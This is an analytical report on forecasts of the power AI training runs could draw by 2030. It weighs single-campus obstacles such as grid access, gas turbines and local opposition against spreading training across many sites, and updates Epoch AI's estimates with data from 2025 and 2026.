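Most forecasts published since 2024 exceed 5 GW for 2030, but they measure different things. In January 2025 the research organization RAND estimated that one training run could demand up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. RAND extrapolated the growth in training computation and calculated the power it would require. Campuses passed 1 GW two years before RAND's 2028 date, although a campus that size may not use all its power for one run.

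Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the power requirements of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every 13 months. Extending that trend to 2030 gives a second estimate of about 9 GW for the leading system. Most of the difference from the 30 GW above comes from the slower doubling time, so such results depend heavily on the period chosen.

The white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI noted that only the lower end of this range was consistent with the multi-gigawatt data centers that companies had already announced. It added that a run could use several campuses, so a 16 GW run would not require a 16 GW site.

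All three forecasts estimate how much power AI developers would need if growth continued, not how much a campus could get, so they do not show that the 5 GW upper end was too low.

### What could stop a 5 GW campus

The most familiar obstacle is the grid. Developers wait about five years for a connection, so one that first asks for 5 GW in 2027 could easily miss 2030. Competition for power is also intense. Axios reports that companies have asked Arizona's largest utility for nearly 17 GW of new power, twice the capacity it now operates.

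On-site gas avoids much of this wait because the developer does not need a utility to study the connection and build new lines. A pipeline brings gas to generators on or beside the campus, which send electricity straight to the data center. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites use or plan to use this method. It costs more, partly because a campus without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some fail. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect data centers with a combined capacity of more than 40 GW to have on-site gas power by 2028. They also report that workers are installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, enough to supply 1 GW for almost six hours.

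But developers must then find the generators. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, was already taking orders in 2025 for delivery near the end of the decade. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that even SpaceX, which has moved fastest, has secured somewhat more than 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of planned data centers. Developers can use fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, in place of scarce turbines. Oracle chose them for New Mexico for another reason, switching from turbines after a newspaper reported that the project would need a million gallons of water a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

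On-site gas generation also pollutes and requires air permits. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that Mississippi regulators counted 69 temporary turbines at the plant that supplies one of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centers, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. A 5 GW campus would need several times as many, and regulators and neighbors elsewhere may be less willing to accept them.

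Finance looks like a weaker constraint, though the sums are large. A campus with 5 GW of facility power would cost roughly $135 billion to $160 billion at the New Mexico site's projected cost per megawatt, compared with $100 billion for the original Stargate. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would depend more on borrowing. But in its August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

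Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. The developer in Pinal County offered to cap its use of fresh water and pay for energy infrastructure, but still lost the vote. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a small Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. A single 5 GW campus is especially exposed because one county can block all of it, while a developer with five 1 GW sites can lose one and still build the other four.

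## Judging the forecast for training spread across many sites

A developer that cannot get 5 GW in one place could divide a training run among several campuses, each drawing on a different part of the grid. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the best-supplied company in the United States could get 2 to 45 GW this way, with a central estimate of about 8 GW. Epoch based its single-campus range mostly on companies' plans, but it derived the multi-campus range from a chain of estimates about the whole data center industry. Newer data are now available for most of those estimates.

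### How Epoch calculated 2 to 45 GW

The central calculation has four steps.

1. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring them to about 90 GW in 2030.
2. AI took up only about 3 GW. Other uses, such as websites and ordinary cloud computing, took up the remaining 37 GW and would need about 60 GW in 2030 if they grew 8% a year. That leaves 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most AI computing power might hold 33% of this, or 10 GW.
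4. It might put 80% of its share into a single training run, or 8 GW.

The 33% came from estimates of chip ownership. Epoch's researchers thought Google was the largest owner, with the equivalent of 400,000 to 1.4 million H100s at the start of 2024, out of 1.5 to 3.5 million in all. The 80% came from a simple model of how a developer divides its computing power. If training and serving customers take equal amounts in 2029, and training then grows fourfold while serving the 2029 models takes the same amount as before, training would take 80% of the total in 2030.

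The growth rate matters most because AI gets whatever capacity other uses leave. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, it would be less than a third larger, at about 120 GW, but the capacity left for AI would double to 60 GW. The researchers considered growth of 10% to 30% achievable, and thought one training run might get 16% to 40% of AI capacity. At 10% growth, 11 GW is left for AI, and 16% of that is a little under 2 GW. At 30% growth, 133 GW is left, and 40% of that is 53 GW. The published range stops at 45 GW, presumably because the growth rate and the run's share are unlikely to both be at their highest values.

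The top of the range is more than 20 times the bottom, so the outcome would probably fall inside it even if the method were poor. The central estimate of 8 GW is a better test, and it mattered more to Epoch's conclusion. If power converts to computation at the same rate as for a single campus, 8 GW could support 2.6e29 FLOP in 200 days. A 5 GW campus would need an unusually long run to reach even 2e29 FLOP.

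### Why distance is a minor obstacle

Developers train a model on batches of data and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, after each batch. Several sites can therefore use data parallelism, in which they keep identical copies of the model, process different parts of a batch, and exchange only the adjustments. The sites communicate once per batch, while the much more frequent exchanges between chips stay inside each site.

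To test whether distance would slow training, Epoch's researchers imagined an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber joining all the major US data center hubs. Signals in fiber travel about 200,000 km a second, so a trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds (ms), and one synchronization, which needs two trips, takes 110 ms. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million synchronizations. With 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch, the run could reach about 6e31 FLOP, 300 times larger than the trend required.

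Bandwidth, the amount of data the fiber can carry each second, is a tighter limit. A single high-end switch in 2024 handled 51.2 terabits per second. At that rate, each synchronization of a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds, and the largest possible 300-day run would be 3e28 FLOP. But operators can use many switches at once, and switches keep improving. The researchers expected connections of 4 to 20 petabits (4,000 to 20,000 terabits) per second between neighboring sites by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. At the low end of these ranges, bandwidth would limit a 45 GW network, which has enough power for 2e30 FLOP, but would be just enough for the 200-day run on 8 GW.

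### A design for 10 GW across 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI tested the idea in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. These plants have spare capacity because utilities build for the hours of highest demand. The plant with the most, in Maryland, generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year.

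A 4,800 km fiber network would connect the sites. They would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips and could complete a training run of 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. That amount of compute is a third of what the 2024 forecast's assumptions would give for 10 GW, because the design uses chips already on sale and assumes 30% utilization instead of 40%.

The example model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the sites would compute for about 4.8 seconds between exchanges. Over connections of 6 petabits per second, each exchange would take about 220 ms, including 24 ms for the signal to travel. Even if computing stopped during every exchange, the run would take at most 5 days longer.

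The network would cost about $410 million: $290 million for installing the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so connecting the sites would add almost nothing to the total.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Beyond a certain point, enlarging a batch adds little to what the model learns. The researchers extrapolated their batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from experiments on much smaller training runs, whereas the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the sites would have to exchange updates about every 270 ms, and a 220 ms exchange could lengthen the run by about 80%. More bandwidth would reduce the delay, but not below about 9%, because the signal takes time to travel through the fiber.

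Epoch AI concluded that a training run spread across many sites is technically feasible but that companies would probably enlarge single sites first. Long connections add points of failure, and a developer would need permits for sites and fiber in many states. A single campus can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. The main reason to spread out is easier access to power. Utilities prefer smaller customers, whom they can more easily replace if an AI company fails, and large requests wait longest for a grid connection. Epoch also cited an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if those centers cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

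One reason for spreading training across sites has since weakened. In October 2025 the researchers knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Stargate's New Mexico site and Colossus 2 are now exceptions. So far companies have done what Epoch expected, and on-site gas has let them continue for longer than Epoch seemed to anticipate.

### Training across sites in practice

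Google has trained at least two generations of its Gemini models across several buildings. Its 2023 technical report on Gemini Ultra mentions "multiple data centers" but doesn't give the distance between them. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across buildings near one another. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

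Microsoft has gone furthest in planning to spread training across many sites. It wants to connect its large AI data centers, including the Fairwater sites, "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and each region is a group of data centers in one area.

These examples are better evidence that training can be spread across sites than that it can be done at the forecast's scale. Google's buildings may have shared a local grid, in which case spreading training across them did little to relieve a shortage of power. Nvidia's test covered a substantial distance, but it used two sites instead of the 23 in the 10 GW design, and its model was about one two-hundredth the size.

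Other methods reduce how much the sites need to communicate. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If the 23 sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps, they could keep the delay under 5% with about 12 terabits per second instead of 6,000, which is less than a quarter of what one switch can handle. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation. The original experiments used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, so they are weak evidence about models with trillions.

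Changes in how developers train models also make it easier to spread training across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which different sites can do largely independently. The researchers based their 10 GW design on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because it is the hardest case for a network of distant sites.

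### Updating the estimate with data from 2025 and 2026

Data centers are growing much faster than the 2024 calculation assumed. Goldman Sachs expects their US power demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 (up 32%) and 66 GW in 2027 (up 61%). That forecast assumes capacity will reach roughly 95 GW, already more than Epoch's central figure for 2030. In Virginia, 451 Research forecasts growth of 27.7% in 2026, to 16.6 GW, whereas the main utility had planned for 10% to 15% a year, according to S&P Global (2026).

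AI is also taking a larger share of the total. In the 2024 calculation, AI had a third of US capacity in 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use more power than conventional data center hardware by 2027, though that forecast is global.

The best estimate of AI's total power capacity comes from chip sales. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's rated power by 2.5 to include servers, networks and cooling. For an H100 that gives 1,750 W, close to the 1,700 W used in the 2024 forecast, so the two estimates measure nearly the same thing. Some of the chips may not yet have been installed in a data center.

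The 30 GW figure is worldwide. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that the United States accounts for a "large share" of AI's power demand but doesn't give a number. If that share is between half and three-quarters, the country had 15 to 22.5 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, at least half of what Epoch's central calculation had allowed for 2030. Ostrovsky also writes that US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. That would take growth of 46% a year from 15 GW, or 35% a year from 22.5 GW, compared with recent growth of about 100%.

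The table repeats the last steps of the 2024 calculation with these figures. The three columns on the right use the low, central and high values for the share of AI capacity that one training run might get.

| Basis | US AI capacity | 16% | 26% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 calculation for 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW | 8 GW | 12 GW |
| End of 2025, half of world total | 15 GW | 2 GW | 4 GW | 6 GW |
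| End of 2025, three-quarters of world total | 22.5 GW | 4 GW | 6 GW | 9 GW |
| Trend to 2030 | 100 GW | 16 GW | 26 GW | 40 GW |

With the original shares, the central estimate for 2030 rises from 8 to 26 GW. This is still within the range of 2 to 45 GW, although the 100 GW figure extrapolates the trend without assessing what the grid and gas suppliers can deliver. Supply is growing quickly. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts about 50 GW of new data centers worldwide in 2027, with more than 24 GW already in an advanced stage of construction. It mentions an investor who thought only 25 GW would be built, which would still be most of the capacity that Epoch had expected US AI to have in 2030.

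The 26% now looks too high. Google's share of the chips was a poor guide to how much one developer could use, because a cloud company like Google rents many of its chips to others. Epoch AI has since found that the top AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computing power, though OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. The 9 GW planned for OpenAI's US Stargate sites would be about 9% of a 100 GW total.

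The two errors roughly cancel out. If the leading developer held only 10% of 100 GW and put 80% of that into one run, it would have 8 GW, the same as in the 2024 forecast. An 8 GW network looks attainable by 2030, but 26 GW would require one company to control far more of the country's AI capacity than any known plan would give it.

### How much of the power goes to single training runs

Companies' training runs are still far smaller than these amounts of power would allow. The largest one Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5e26 FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that 1 to 5 GW could support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, which is 20 to 600 times as large.

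Part of the gap comes from the forecast's assumption that chips will be more efficient in 2030. With the chips and utilization in the 10 GW design, a 1 GW campus could complete 5e27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Large models also arrive some time after the campuses that train them. The first campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, and a model that trained there for several months might only now be ready for release.

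But the latest evidence suggests that developers are also choosing smaller runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. A 1 GW campus with the chips in the 10 GW design could finish a run of 1e26 FLOP in about two days.

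The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guessed that Anthropic's next, larger model might take about 1.5e27 FLOP. That would still be less than a sixth of the forecast's lower end.

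Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than 25% of the computing used for research and development at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Serving customers takes additional computing.

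The 80% in the 2024 calculation refers to a developer's power while a run is under way, so this does not directly contradict it. A run that took 80% of a company's capacity for 100 days would use only 22% of its computing over a year. But the company would have to put off most of its experiments and find other chips for its customers for over three months. Fast progress in algorithms makes this harder to justify.

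Small training runs are evidence of how companies use their power, not of how much they can get. A campus has the same turbines and substations whether it is used to train one model, train ten, or serve customers. If Anthropic needed less than 1e26 FLOP to train a model, it had no reason to devote a gigawatt to the run for months, so we can't infer from the run's size whether it could have. The small runs do cast doubt on the other half of Epoch's 2024 work, the projection that the largest run would grow to 2e29 FLOP and need about 6 GW.

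That projection could still come true. Training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to go from 5e26 to 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, slightly less than the fivefold average that Epoch AI has measured for leading language models since 2020. But Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in any single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. Developers may also delay or limit pretraining for safety reasons. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on how far they advance pretraining until they can better monitor and understand their models.
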